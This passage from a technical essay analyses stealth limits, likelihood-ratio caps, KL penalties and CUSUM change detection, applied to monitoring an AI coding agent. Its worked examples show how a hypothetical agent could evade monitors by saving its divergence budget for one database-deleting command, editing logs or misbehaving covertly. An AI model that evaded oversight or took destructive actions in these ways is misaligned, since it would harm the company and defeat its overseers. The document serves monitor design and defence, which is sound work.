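The average damage vanishes in the same way. Suppose an attacker falsifies a single command, making the reactor 100 °C hotter than the controller expects, and then stops. The filter's error falls from 100 °C to 45 °C, 20 °C and 9 °C, and after ten steps it is well below a tenth of a degree. The squared errors add up to about 12,500. The weighted error is normally 0.5, and the attack increases it by 1.25 when averaged over 10,000 steps, by 0.0125 over a million steps, and by nothing in the theorem's infinite average.

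This attack produces about 6,300 nats of evidence, more than half of them in the first reading after the command takes effect, so even a crude detector would catch it. The definition still counts it as stealthy for every positive ε. It also counts the attack as harmless, though it would destroy a reactor that can't survive being 100 °C too hot.

In finite runs too, averaging over a longer period lets a single command do more damage. At ε = 0.1, a run of 10,000 steps has a total allowance of 1,000 nats. If the attacker spreads it evenly, the average weighted error rises by 0.77. Using it all on a single command adds only 0.2 to the average but makes the temperature jump by 40 °C. Over a million steps, the allowance is 100,000 nats, enough for a jump of 400 °C.

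The coding agent is a simpler case. Suppose it deletes the customer database with a command that looks like the routine removal of a test database, and that a well-behaved agent would issue that command at that point with probability 1 in 1,000. If the agent behaves normally before and afterwards and the monitor sees only its commands, the total divergence is ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. That is 0.0007 nats per action over a day of 10,000 actions and 0.000007 over a million. If the database is worth $5 million, the average loss is $500 per action over the day and $5 over a million actions. The average divergence and average loss both go to zero as the agent keeps working, but the total loss remains $5 million.

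The derivation requires the divergence K to be finite. If a well-behaved agent would never issue the command, K is infinite and a detector could recognise the command without false alarms. This would help only if the alarm came before the command ran, so detection delay matters even when the evidence is perfect.

### What the plant contributes

The theorem can still be useful for plants. Engineers can often rely on averages because real plants have properties that the definition of stealth leaves out.

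Inertia is probably the most important of these. The theorem allows the attacker to send any command, even one that heats the reactor by 100 °C in a single step. No real command could do that, because heaters and cooling valves have a maximum power and the vessel contains tonnes of liquid. Suppose the largest falsified command can shift the temperature by only 0.5 °C per step. Even if the attacker sends it every time, the filter's error levels off at about 0.9 °C. Each reading then yields about 0.4 nats of evidence, so the attacker can't use a whole day's allowance on one command.

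A coding agent's tools have no such maximum power. An operator can add something like inertia, for instance by limiting how many records the agent may delete per hour, but the protection then comes from that limit and has to be justified separately.

The added error fades after an attack stops because the error dynamics are stable. In the reactor, the filter's error shrinks to 45% of its previous size at each step because untampered readings keep correcting it. The plant itself doesn't have to be stable. The first numerical example of Bai and colleagues has a state that would grow without limit if uncontrolled, but the filter's error still dies out. To keep the average damage high, an attacker has to keep disturbing the plant, which produces more evidence.

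A deleted database does not return to its earlier state on its own. If a defender counts the loss only once, its contribution to the average damage goes to zero as the agent takes more actions. Counting the loss again at every later action, for as long as the database is missing, would keep the average damage high, as it should be. But the agent could cause this permanent damage with one command that adds 6.9 nats of divergence, so the average divergence would still go to zero and the theorem's inequality would be false for such an agent.

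The proof also depends on the damage being visible in the measurements. Anand and colleagues give an example where it isn't. In their model of seven connected water tanks, the operator measures the level in tank 1 but cares about the level in tank 6. An attack on the pump commands keeps the detector's signal below its threshold while causing a large deviation in tank 6's level.

The contrast is even clearer when the attacker controls the measurements. *An Optimal Linear Attack Strategy on Remote State Estimation* (Liu, Ni and colleagues, 2020) uses the same definition of ε-stealth, but its attacker alters the sensor data on its way to a remote estimator. The paper shows that an attack with a KL divergence of exactly zero can still increase the estimation error. With the reactor's numbers, its formula gives a mean squared error about 9.5 times the normal one, or a typical error of 2.2 °C instead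 of 0.7 °C. This error is larger than the table above allows at one nat per step, even though no detector could do better than guess. The theorem of Bai and colleagues rules this out only because it assumes the attacker cannot alter the sensor data.

For an agent, the closest equivalent of falsified sensor data is a log that the agent can edit. Even an accurate log can fail to reveal damage. If a customer's records leave the company inside an ordinary-looking upload, the log may show only a successful upload, and the company might not learn of the leak for months.

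### A checklist for any such bound

Anyone who meets a claim of the form "a stealthy attacker can do at most this much damage" can test it by asking four things:

1. What does the monitor observe? The answer should cover who could falsify the observations and whether the damage would appear in them. Anand and colleagues note that an attacker who knows the plant fully and controls both its commands and its sensors can carry out attacks that are provably undetectable.
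2. How does the bound measure stealth? A limit on the average per step lets the attacker save evidence up for a single action. A limit on every action separately doesn't, although it may still permit one action that is bad enough.
3. How does the bound measure damage? An average squared error, a total cost, the highest value reached and the chance of leaving a safe region can give very different verdicts on the same attack.
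4. Over what horizon does it hold? A statement about the infinite long run implies nothing about tomorrow. According to Anand and colleagues, there are no general guidelines for choosing a finite horizon either.

Even a small change in the period over which stealth is measured can matter a great deal. *Stealthy bias injection attack detection based on Kullback-Leibler divergence* (Dong and Teixeira, 2026) measures stealth at a single instant, partly because divergence over a long horizon is hard to use when designing a filter. The attacker adds a constant error to some of the sensor readings. In the reactor, adding 1 °C to the temperature reading produces 0.5 nats of evidence in the first reading, 0.15 in the next and eventually only 0.017 per reading, because the filter gradually adapts to the false value. A defender worried about one-step harm should care mainly about the first number,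 but a long-run average gives the last one, which is about 30 times smaller.

Defining stealth by the alarm rate can leave the possible damage unlimited. In *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems*, an attacker who only has to keep alarms at their normal rate could drive the plant into any state, apparently because this definition doesn't limit the size of the deviation once an alarm sounds. An agent whose monitor gives 100 false alarms a day would have 100 similar opportunities a day, unless somebody investigates each alarm in time.

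The next table gives the answers for four of these works.

| Work | What the monitor observes | Stealth | Damage | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Honest readings from a plant with false commands | Average KL divergence per step | Mean squared prediction error | Infinite average |
| Liu and colleagues | Sensor data that the attacker has altered | Average KL divergence per step | Mean squared state error, relative to normal | Infinite average |
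| Dong and Teixeira | Readings with a constant bias on some sensors | KL divergence at one instant | Weighted size of the bias, for example by how far it shifts the plant | Start of the attack, one step later, or steady state |
| Khazraei and colleagues | False camera images and sensor readings | Best detector's advantage over guessing, on the whole record | Distance from the desired state | Every step |

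Suppose a vendor tells the software company that an agent that stays below 0.001 nats per action on its command log causes at most $50 of damage a day in the long run. The company should first check that the agent can't write to the log, and that the log would show whether a deletion hit the test database or the live one. The stealth limit is an average, so it allows about 10 nats in a day of 10,000 actions, which is enough for one command that a well-behaved agent would issue at that point with a probability of 1 in 22,000. The damage is also an average, and losing a $5 million database once every 274 years works out at $50 a day. Because the claim covers only the long run, that loss could happen on the first day. The company would learn much more from a limit on the probability that the agent deletes the database on any given day.

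## Calculating the chance of catastrophe that a stealth limit leaves open

Control theorists have also measured damage by the probability of a disaster. Unlike a long-run average, this measure captures a single catastrophic event. A defender can also use it to turn a stealth limit into a limit on the chance that the coding agent deletes the customer database. The chance this second limit allows is often much higher than you would expect from the small number of nats in the stealth limit.

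### Measures that register a single disaster

Milošević, Sandberg and Johansson (2018), in *Estimating the Impact of Cyber-Attack Strategies for Stochastic Control Systems*, calculate how likely a stealthy attacker can make it that a critical state leaves its safe region. A critical state is a quantity that must stay within limits, such as the temperature in a tank. They rescale each one so that its limits are −1 and 1, and define the impact of an attack as

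I₁ = max P(|z_i(k)| ≥ 1),

where z_i(k) is critical state i at step k and the maximum runs over all critical states and all steps. The attacker must keep the average KL divergence per step at or below ε during the same period.

Milošević and colleagues can compute I₁ exactly. The attack signal moves the mean of each critical state but doesn't change its variance, so the most dangerous signal is the one that moves the mean furthest. The stealth limit restricts the signal's size. Finding the most dangerous signal for one state at one step within that limit is a convex optimisation problem, which standard software solves efficiently, and I₁ is the largest of the resulting probabilities. The review by Anand and colleagues appears to attribute the exact solution to the paper's other measure, the expected size of the largest deviation, but Milošević and colleagues prove only a lower bound for that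 measure.

Their example is a process that mixes hot and cold water to keep a tank at a constant temperature. The attacker is limited to a total of 3.3 nats over 11 readings and can exploit one of two unprotected network links. Blocking signals does more harm through one link, while replaying old readings or adding a constant bias does more through the other. A defender who considered only one kind of attack could easily secure the wrong link first.

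I₁ can be misleading when applied to an agent, because it is the largest of many separate probabilities, not the chance that something goes wrong at some point. If each of the coding agent's 10,000 daily actions had an independent 0.1% chance of deleting the database, I₁ would be 0.1%, but the database would almost certainly be deleted by the end of the day.

The measure also leaves out attacks that break the stealth limit. Milošević and colleagues set an attack's impact to zero when no version of it satisfies the limit. Rerouting attacks, which swap signals between channels, scored zero for this reason, although in an earlier study without noise they had done about as much harm as blocking or bias attacks. A harmful attack can therefore score zero because it is easy to detect, as would happen if an agent deleted the database with one conspicuous command.

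Milošević and colleagues mention a variant, the ambush attack, that better suits an agent able to cause a catastrophe with a single action. The attacker prepares stealthily for some time and then strikes without trying to hide, so the defender should measure damage over a longer period than the one used for stealth. They say their analysis extends to this case, but they don't work it out.

Murguia, Shames and colleagues (2018), in *Security Metrics of Networked Control Systems*, study the stealthy reachable set, which contains every state to which an attacker can bring the plant without triggering the monitor. They propose two security metrics, the volume of this set and its distance from critical states such as an overfull tank. Nobody can compute the set exactly in general, so they enclose it in an ellipsoid. No stealthy attack can reach the critical states if the ellipsoid doesn't overlap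 them, but if it does, an attacker may or may not be able to reach them.

The simulated plant has three sensors. If an attacker falsifies only one, the ellipsoid stays at least 4.2 units from the critical states, but it overlaps them if the attacker falsifies sensor 2 and either of the others. Volume alone is a poor guide to danger, because falsifying sensor 3 gives a larger ellipsoid than falsifying sensor 1 (a volume of 219 against 151), but one that is slightly further from the critical states.

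A reachable set involves no averaging, so it includes even a single bad state. For the coding agent, the measure reduces to whether any sequence of commands can delete the database without raising an alarm. With any imperfect monitor, some sequence probably can, but the company still wouldn't know how likely the deletion is. Murguia and colleagues also assume that ordinary disturbances have a known maximum size, which lets them build a monitor that eventually raises no false alarms. Nobody knows such a maximum for a well-behaved agent's odd actions.

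For some plants, the worst stealthy damage is infinite. Anand and colleagues regard this as a critical vulnerability, and note that the attacker may not need unlimited energy to exploit it, because an unstable process can amplify a small push. An infinite value also makes designing the best controller an ill-posed problem. The coding agent, by contrast, can lose at most the $5 million database, so the company already knows that stealthy damage is bounded and would learn nothing from a proof of it.

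### Stealth over the whole record

Bai and colleagues limit the average rate at which evidence builds up, whereas Khazraei and Pajic (2022), in *Resiliency of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy Sensor Attacks*, limit how well a detector can do with everything it has seen. A detector that ignores the data and guesses is as likely to raise an alarm during an attack as without one. Khazraei and Pajic call an attack ε-stealthy if no detector can make the probability of detecting it exceed the probability of a false alarm by more than ε, however many readings the detector has seen.

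An attack is (ε, α)-successful if it is ε-stealthy at all times and at some moment moves the plant's state at least a distance α from its operating point, where α lies beyond the safe region. *Vulnerability Analysis of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy False Data Injection Attacks* (Khazraei and Pajic, 2023) instead measures the distance from where the plant would have been without the attack. Under both definitions the state needs to reach that distance only once, so harm done in a single step can count.

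Suppose that the coding agent's log always shows whether the customer database still exists. One possible detector raises an alarm exactly when the database disappears. If the agent is ε-stealthy, this detector can't do better than the definition allows, so

p ≤ q + ε,

where p is the probability of deletion under attack and q is the probability under nominal behaviour. With ε = 0.1 and q equal to one in a million, the chance of deletion is at most about 10%.

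This limit improves on one that restricts only the average rate, because it rules out an agent that is certain to delete the database. But if each day counts as a separate record, the agent could still delete the database on one day in ten.

Khazraei and Pajic also give a condition on the total KL divergence that guarantees ε-stealth:

K ≤ ln(1/(1 − ε²)).

For ε = 0.1, the total KL divergence must be at most about 0.01 nats, which is much stricter than the definition of ε-stealthy. An agent that behaves normally on nine days out of ten and otherwise makes a deletion that looks like a nominal one is still 0.1-stealthy, but it produces about 1.06 nats a day, about a hundred times the limit. A defender can therefore conclude much more from a limit on the KL divergence than from knowing that no detector beats guessing by more than 10 percentage points.

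### Turning nats into a probability

Let K be the KL divergence of the whole record, and consider any event that the record reveals, such as the loss of the database. The chain rule, which Khazraei and colleagues state as a lemma, splits the evidence into two parts:

K = d(p‖q) + (average divergence of the rest of the record, given whether the event happened),

where

d(p‖q) = p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

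The term in brackets can't be negative, so d(p‖q) ≤ K. This is an instance of the data-processing inequality, which also gave the earlier limit on false alarms after an attack that stops. Here the yes-or-no question is whether the disaster happened, instead of whether a detector raised an alarm.

No simple formula gives the largest p, but a computer can find it quickly. For a calculation by hand, one can use the slightly looser condition

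p × (ln(p/q) − 1) ≤ K.

If q is one in a million and K is 0.01 nats, p = 0.16% gives 0.0016 × (7.38 − 1) ≈ 0.0102, which is just over the limit. The largest p the limit allows is therefore slightly below 0.16%.

The table gives the largest possible probability of the event for different budgets.

| Nominal probability | With 0.01 nats | With 1 nat | Nats needed for certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.82% | 22% | 6.9 |
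| 1 in a million | 0.16% | 9.5% | 13.8 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.08% | 5.9% | 20.7 |

A 0.16% chance of catastrophe is about 1,600 times the nominal chance. If both figures are daily, the company's expected loss on its $5 million database rises from $5 to about $7,900 a day.

Making the disaster rarer under nominal behaviour helps surprisingly little. When the nominal probability falls from one in a million to one in a billion, the limit on the chance of disaster at 0.01 nats only halves, because the number of nats needed to reach a given chance depends on the logarithm of the nominal probability. A company that wants to limit the chance of disaster to one in 10,000 a day, with a nominal probability of one in a million, needs a budget of about 0.00036 nats for the whole day. At that rate the agent would take more than seven years to produce one nat of evidence, so the company couldn't realistically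 confirm the limit by watching the agent.

The KL divergence alone cannot give a lower limit on p than this one, because an agent can reach this limit exactly. It does so if it changes only how often the disaster happens and otherwise behaves as a well-behaved agent would in the same circumstances, which makes the part in brackets zero.

Whether the budget is a total or an average matters a great deal. If a limit of even 0.01 nats per action applies only to the average, the total allowed reaches 13.8 nats after about 1,400 actions, which the coding agent takes in under three and a half hours. From then on, the limit allows the agent to cause with certainty a disaster that would nominally have a one-in-a-million chance.

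Enforcing the limit on each action separately doesn't solve the problem. If the nominal probability is one in a million for each action, the agent can take a 0.16% chance of deleting the database each time, and after 10,000 actions it will almost certainly have deleted it.

Textbooks often use a simpler result, Pinsker's inequality:

|p − q| ≤ √(K/2).

With a budget of 0.01 nats, Pinsker's inequality limits the increase in probability to about 7%, which is correct but roughly 45 times the exact figure. The inequality ignores q, the event's probability under nominal behaviour, and it becomes useless once the budget reaches 2 nats. A defender who has only a rough idea of q may still prefer it.

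An attacker at a plant may be able to do far less with the same budget. Suppose a normally distributed temperature has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding a dangerous threshold, and the attacker can only shift its mean. A shift of c standard deviations uses c²/2 nats. With 0.01 nats, the attacker can shift the mean by 0.14 standard deviations, which raises the chance to about two in a million. With 1 nat, the chance rises to about 0.04%, compared with 9.5% in the table. A constant shift leaves evidence in every ordinary reading, whereas an agent can behave normally nearly all the time and only rarely do something extreme. So a reassuring calculation for a plant, such as one using Milošević and colleagues' method, may not hold for an agent.

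### Impossible events and invisible harm

If the event never happens under nominal behaviour, a finite budget rules it out, because giving it any positive probability would make the KL divergence infinite. This guarantee covers only agents that keep within the budget. An agent that exceeds it can still delete the database, and even a perfectly reliable alarm would sound only after the deletion.

Khazraei and Pajic similarly point out that in a plant without noise, even a tiny change to the readings is in theory detectable. Real agents are rarely so predictable, and a command that is missing from last year's logs may still have a small nominal probability. If that probability is one in a billion, 20.7 nats are enough to make the command certain, whereas no finite number of nats would be enough if the probability were zero.

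Harm that the monitor doesn't record is a more serious problem, because the inequality doesn't restrict it. Khazraei and Pajic's 2023 paper considers a plant that is unstable without control and has a controller that quickly corrects deviations. An attacker who knows the system perfectly and controls all the sensors can drive the true state as far away as they like while keeping ε arbitrarily close to zero. The monitor receives readings that describe a healthy plant, so its record contains almost no evidence of the attack.

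To be stealthier, the attacker mainly has to wait longer. In the proof, the upper limit on the evidence is proportional to the square of the initial falsification, while the real deviation grows exponentially. If deviations grow by 10% per step, making the initial falsification 100 times smaller reduces the limit on the evidence 10,000-fold but delays the damage by only about 48 steps. An attacker with less accurate knowledge is less stealthy.

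Better control can make a system more vulnerable. Khazraei and colleagues find that vehicles and other camera-guided systems are easier to attack stealthily when their controllers settle them more quickly, because the traces of the falsification also fade sooner.

These results are consistent with the inequality p ≤ q + ε, which would apply if the record showed the plant's true state. But if the coding agent's log records only that it deleted a storage volume, and a well-behaved agent deletes a test volume every day, no stealth limit on the log can stop the agent from deleting the live database's volume instead.

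The inequality still holds for unrecorded harm if the chance of that harm, given the log, is the same under attack as under nominal behaviour. This would be the case if a fault at the cloud provider gave each deletion command a fixed 1% chance of hitting the wrong volume, but not if the agent picks the volume.

### Capping the likelihood ratio

KL divergence allows so much because it averages the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. A disaster can become a thousand times likelier and still add little to the average, provided it remains fairly rare. A likelihood-ratio cap prevents this by requiring

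P(x) ≤ c × Q(x) for every x,

where P is the agent's actual behaviour, Q is nominal behaviour and c is a fixed number. Adding up the outcomes that make up an event shows that no event can be more than c times as likely as under nominal behaviour.

If an action has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the database under nominal behaviour, a tenfold cap lets that chance rise to at most one in 100,000. Over 10,000 such actions, the chance of losing the database is at most 10%, because the chance that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their chances.

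A 10% chance of catastrophe each day is too high for most companies, but nominal behaviour would already carry a risk of about 1% a day here. Reducing that nominal risk is now worthwhile, because if the nominal probability falls to one in a billion per action, the daily limit falls from 10% to 0.01%. Under the KL limit, the same improvement only halved the permitted chance.

A tenfold cap is fairly loose when measured in nats, since it permits a divergence of up to ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, per action. But a KL limit of 2.3 nats would let a one-in-a-million event happen with a probability of about 20%, which is 20,000 times more than the cap allows.

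The cap also limits every kind of loss at once. The expected value of any non-negative loss is at most c times its expected value under nominal behaviour. The defender therefore doesn't need a complete list of possible disasters, although someone still has to know that disasters are rare enough under nominal behaviour.

A cap on each action prevents catastrophe only if a well-behaved agent would be very unlikely to cause one in every situation the capped agent can reach. Suppose a well-behaved agent almost never deletes a production volume, but does so 10% of the time when somebody has marked the volume as obsolete. If the capped agent can get a volume marked as obsolete, a cap of ten times the well-behaved agent's probability lets it delete that volume with certainty. Capping the probability of a whole day's actions instead avoids this problem, because the well-behaved agent's probability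 for a day already accounts for how often each situation arises.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, an AI safety researcher then at MIRI, designed an agent that obeys such a cap and called it a quantilizer. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), explains her motivation. An agent that maximises expected utility can find terrible solutions when its utility function leaves out something people care about. For example, an agent whose only task is to win money on the stock market has no reason to avoid causing a crash.

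A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a trusted person would take, and ranks them by estimated utility. A 10% quantilizer chooses at random from the top 10% of the distribution. Each of these actions becomes ten times as likely as in the base distribution, and the others become impossible, so the agent stays within a tenfold cap. A 100% quantilizer imitates the trusted person. As the percentage approaches zero, the quantilizer becomes an ordinary maximiser that picks the best action in the base distribution.

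No other agent with the same cap can have a higher expected score, because the quantilizer puts as much probability on the best actions as the cap allows. But its safety depends on its base distribution. If one in 20 of the trusted person's actions would cause a catastrophe and these score well, half of a 10% quantilizer's actions could be catastrophic.

A program can get a similar cap by drawing ten actions from the base distribution and carrying out the one with the highest score. An action can be chosen only if it is among the ten, so it is at most ten times as likely as it is in the base distribution. This takes about ten times as much computation, but the cap holds even if the scores are poor.

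### KL penalties in reinforcement learning

Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning often use a KL penalty instead. The model earns reward for good outputs and loses some for moving away from a trusted base model. Because the penalty acts during training, it doesn't depend on the agent wanting to avoid detection. The calculation is much the same, with the base model as Q.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives the policy that maximises reward under such a penalty:

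π*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z.

Here π₀ is the base model, r is the reward, β is the strength of the penalty and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The likelihood ratio is exp(r(x)/β)/Z, which has no fixed upper limit if the reward has none. Suppose the base model takes an action one time in a million, and the action's reward is 13.8β higher than that of any other action. The best policy then takes it about half the time, or about 99.8% of the time if the difference is 20β.

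A penalty can still produce a cap if the reward is bounded. When the highest and lowest rewards differ by at most 2.3β, no action becomes more than ten times as likely. This holds for the exact optimum, which real training only approximates.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study rewards that contain errors, as any reward learned from data does. If the errors are heavy-tailed, which roughly means that their probability falls slowly as their size grows, some policies can earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the base model. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, although it needn't involve irreversible harm. If the errors are light-tailed, relaxing the penalty lets the optimal policy reach arbitrarily high utility.

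In the table above, an agent with 0.01 nats of divergence can choose a one-in-a-billion action about half as often as a one-in-a-million action. If the rarer action has 30 times the reward, as it might with heavy tails, choosing it adds about 15 times as much to the average reward. If it has only 1.5 times the reward, as with light tails, it adds less than the more common action would. With heavy tails, the agent can therefore raise its average reward by moving to ever rarer and stranger actions, without increasing the divergence.

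Kwa and colleagues measured existing reward models and found results consistent with light tails, which is some reassurance for models that learn from human ratings. But they point out that heavy tails are common in real-world applications, so future rewards may well have them. A reward equal to the money an agent earns seems a plausible example.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) raises a different objection, which is that the base model usually only predicts what a trusted person would do. Cohen and colleagues use algorithmic information theory to show that if the base model is a Bayesian predictor of a trusted policy, the KL constraint no longer reliably controls an advanced agent.

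The difficulty is roughly that a careful predictor shouldn't rule out behaviour just because it hasn't seen it before, especially in a new situation. Suppose the trusted person would never delete the live database, but the predictor gives that action a probability of one in 1,000. Deleting the database then has an infinite KL divergence from the person's behaviour, but a divergence of only 6.9 nats from the predictor.

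Cohen and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that systems were too weak to show exactly this failure, but they trained a language model with reinforcement learning and found evidence that the theory may be relevant in practice. They propose replacing the principle "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do", so the agent would also avoid actions the trusted person might refuse to take. They describe this alternative as theoretical and not ready for use.

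Replacing the KL limit with a cap doesn't by itself answer Cohen and colleagues' objection. If the predictor wrongly gives the deletion a probability of 0.1%, a tenfold cap still lets the agent choose it with a probability of up to 1%.

### The price of a cap, and why few defenders could certify one

A cap restricts good actions as much as bad ones. If a well-behaved agent finds the right fix for a difficult bug once in 1,000 attempts, an agent under a tenfold cap can find it at most once in 100. People often train agents to do things that the base model rarely does, so a tight cap may remove much of the benefit of training.

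A cap limits useful work more when it covers a whole day. Under a tenfold cap, an agent that doubles the probability of three choices has made that sequence eight times as likely, and doubling a fourth would exceed the cap. It would have to follow nominal behaviour almost exactly for the day's thousands of other actions. A cap on each action leaves much more room for useful work, but then someone has to check how likely the disaster is in every situation.

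A cap is hard to certify because it covers every possible action, including those nobody has observed. Samples can give a reasonable estimate of the average divergence because it mostly reflects what the agent commonly does. But they can easily miss a one-in-a-million command that has become a thousand times more likely. Ruling this out would take thousands of trials in that one situation, and the result might not hold in the next.

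Developers can partly avoid this problem with language models, because they can calculate the probability a model assigns to any particular text. Before the agent runs a command, a program could divide the command's probability under the trained model by its probability under the base model. If this ratio r exceeded 10, the program would let the command through with probability 10/r and otherwise stop the agent. No action except stopping would then be more than ten times as likely as under the base model.

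This would be much harder for agents that write out their reasoning before they act. The same command can follow from an enormous number of lines of reasoning, and its true probability is the sum over all of them. The program could apply the cap to the reasoning and the command together, but small differences add up in long texts. If the difference averages 0.01 nats per token (a word or part of a word), a text of 1,000 tokens typically has a likelihood ratio of around 22,000, so the program would stop the agent nearly every time.

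Even a perfectly enforced cap depends on the nominal probability, and it is more sensitive to errors in that probability than a KL limit is. If the true nominal probability is one in 10,000 instead of one in a million, the highest chance of catastrophe that a KL limit of 0.01 nats allows rises from 0.16% to 0.38%. Under a tenfold cap, the highest chance per action rises a hundredfold, from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000. Over 10,000 actions, the cap would then guarantee nothing, so a defender who relies on it needs good evidence of how rarely a well-behaved agent takes the dangerous action.

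## Checking whether an alarm can come in time

The limits in the previous section don't cover an agent that exceeds its budget. To catch such an agent in time, the company depends on its monitor to raise an alarm early enough. The key measure is the detection delay, the number of actions between the start of misbehaviour and the alarm. Statisticians have worked on shortening such delays since the 1950s, at first for industrial inspection, and know quite precisely how short they can be.

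### Adding up evidence

The standard method is the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954. Noonan (2021), in *Online change-point detection for a transient change*, describes it as a running total that a program updates after every observation:

1. Start the total at zero.
2. After each action, compute how many times likelier the monitor's observation is under misbehaviour than under nominal behaviour, and add the natural logarithm of this ratio to the total.
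3. If the total is now negative, set it back to zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold h.

Suppose the coding agent's monitor gives every command a suspicion score. Under nominal behaviour, the scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and misbehaviour moves the mean to 2. A score of x then adds 2x − 2 nats to the total. This averages −2 under nominal behaviour and +2 during misbehaviour, so the divergence D is 2 nats per action. This monitor is about 500 times as informative as the filter with 0.0039 nats per action. The table shows the monitor over ten commands, with misbehaviour starting at the fourth.

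| Command | Score | Evidence (nats) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −1.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.4 | +0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −3.0 | 0 |
| 4 (misbehaviour starts) | 2.1 | +2.2 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 1.4 | +0.8 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 2.6 | +3.2 | 6.2 |
| 7 | 1.9 | +1.8 | 8.0 |
| 8 | 1.2 | +0.4 | 8.4 |
| 9 | 2.7 | +3.4 | 11.8 |
| 10 | 2.8 | +3.6 | 15.4 |

With a threshold of 12.2, the alarm sounds on the seventh bad command. None of the seven scores is unusual by itself, since a well-behaved agent's scores exceed even 2.8 about 26 times a day.

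The reset to zero keeps past good behaviour from hiding new misbehaviour. Without it, a day of normal work would leave the total near −20,000, and an agent that then started misbehaving would take about 10,000 bad actions to bring the total back to zero.

Let γ be the mean number of actions between false alarms. Under nominal behaviour, a total that starts from zero has at most an e^(−h) chance of reaching h before it falls back to zero, so a threshold of ln γ is always high enough to achieve this mean. For the coding agent, one false alarm in 100 days corresponds to γ = 1,000,000, which gives a threshold of 13.8. By an approximation in Noonan's survey, about 12.2 is enough in this example.

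### How long the best test takes

In 1971 Gary Lorden asked how quickly any test can respond if it has to keep the mean time between false alarms at γ or more. He judged each test by its average delay in the worst case, in which misbehaviour begins at the worst possible moment and after the worst possible run of observations. For CUSUM, this means that the total stands at zero when the trouble starts. Lorden found that for large γ the shortest achievable delay is about

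ln γ / D,

and that CUSUM achieves it. According to Noonan, a later proof showed that CUSUM is exactly optimal by this criterion for every γ, not just for large values.

The formula divides ln γ by D because the total has to climb to roughly ln γ, and misbehaviour raises it by D per action on average. In the example, the delay is 13.8/2, or about 7 actions. Making false alarms ten times rarer would add only about one action to the delay, whereas halving D would double it.

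D measures only the difference that the monitor can observe. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a preliminary monograph by two members of the US Federal Reserve system writing in a personal capacity, gives the example of a coding agent that moves its destructive operations from a scratch branch to the main branch. If the monitors only count these operations, D is zero and only a false alarm would catch the agent.

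### Misbehaviour that shrinks as false alarms get rarer

Lorden's formula assumes that D stays fixed as γ grows. But a patient attacker who knows γ can make each action less unusual when the defender makes false alarms rarer. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, analyse CUSUM against such an attacker. They prove that two formulas which statisticians had long used as approximations become exact as misbehaviour approaches nominal behaviour, under conditions that hold for normal and exponential observations:

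γ = (e^h − h − 1) / D(Q‖P)

average delay = (e^(−h) + h − 1) / D(P‖Q)

As before, P is the distribution under misbehaviour and Q is the distribution under nominal behaviour. Solving the first equation gives the threshold h, and the second then gives the delay. For the filter with 0.0039 nats per action and γ = 1,000,000, the equations give a delay of about 1,800 actions, or more than four hours of the agent's work. Lorden's simpler formula gives about 3,500 actions, so it is inaccurate when the evidence is this weak.

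If the attacker shrinks D so that γ × D stays constant, the delay grows in proportion to γ rather than to its logarithm. Ramtin and colleagues call an attacker covert in this case, because the monitor takes about as long to catch real misbehaviour as to raise a false alarm. With γ = 1,000,000 and D = 0.000001, the average delay is about 464,000 actions, or 46 days. For normally distributed scores, this value of D corresponds to a shift in the mean of 0.0014 standard deviations.

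Such tiny deviations may not do much harm, so Ramtin and colleagues define the total damage before detection as

damage = average delay × g(D),

where g is an increasing function with g(0) = 0. (They use D(Q‖P) here, but for a shifted normal mean both directions give the same value.) A natural choice for normally distributed scores is g(D) = √D, which makes the damage per action proportional to the shift. The table uses this choice with γ = 1,000,000.

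| D (nats per action) | Average delay (actions) | Damage (arbitrary units) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 10 |
| 0.004 | 1,800 | 115 |
| 0.000001 | 464,000 | 464 |
| 0.00000001 | 912,000 | 91 |

Subtle misbehaviour does far more damage here than blatant misbehaviour, unless it is so subtle that even a three-month delay before the alarm doesn't make up for how little damage each act does. Ramtin and colleagues prove that if g(D) = D^ρ, with ρ between 0 and 1, the maximum damage grows like γ^(1−ρ), and that a covert attacker can achieve it. When ρ = 1/2, making false alarms 100 times rarer lets a covert attacker do about ten times as much damage. This result is relevant to an agent that slowly weakens a code base.

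But the definition assumes gradual harm. Multiplying by the delay makes sense only if every action adds about the same expected damage, and setting g(0) = 0 assumes that normal-looking behaviour is harmless. Neither assumption holds when the coding agent deletes the customer database. The company loses $5 million on the first bad action, whether the alarm comes one action later or 464,000, and the loss depends on which volume the agent deleted, not on how unusual the command looked. For one-step harm, the expected loss is $5 million times the probability that the deletion runs before anyone stops it, which an average delay doesn't provide.

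### Replacing the average with a deadline

Sokolov, Spivak and Tartakovsky (2023), in *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration*, distinguish problems where a late alarm is still useful from those where it is worthless. An operator who learns of water contamination after it has ended can still act on it. But they write that once a threat has hit its target, it is too late to detect it. In such cases they would maximise the probability of an alarm within a fixed time instead of minimising the average delay.

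Engineers who monitor satellite navigation already work this way. Standards specify a maximum time to alert, and *Performance Bounds for Finite Moving Average Change Detection Applied to GNSS* (Egea-Roca, Seco-Granados and colleagues, 2017) counts any later alarm as a miss.

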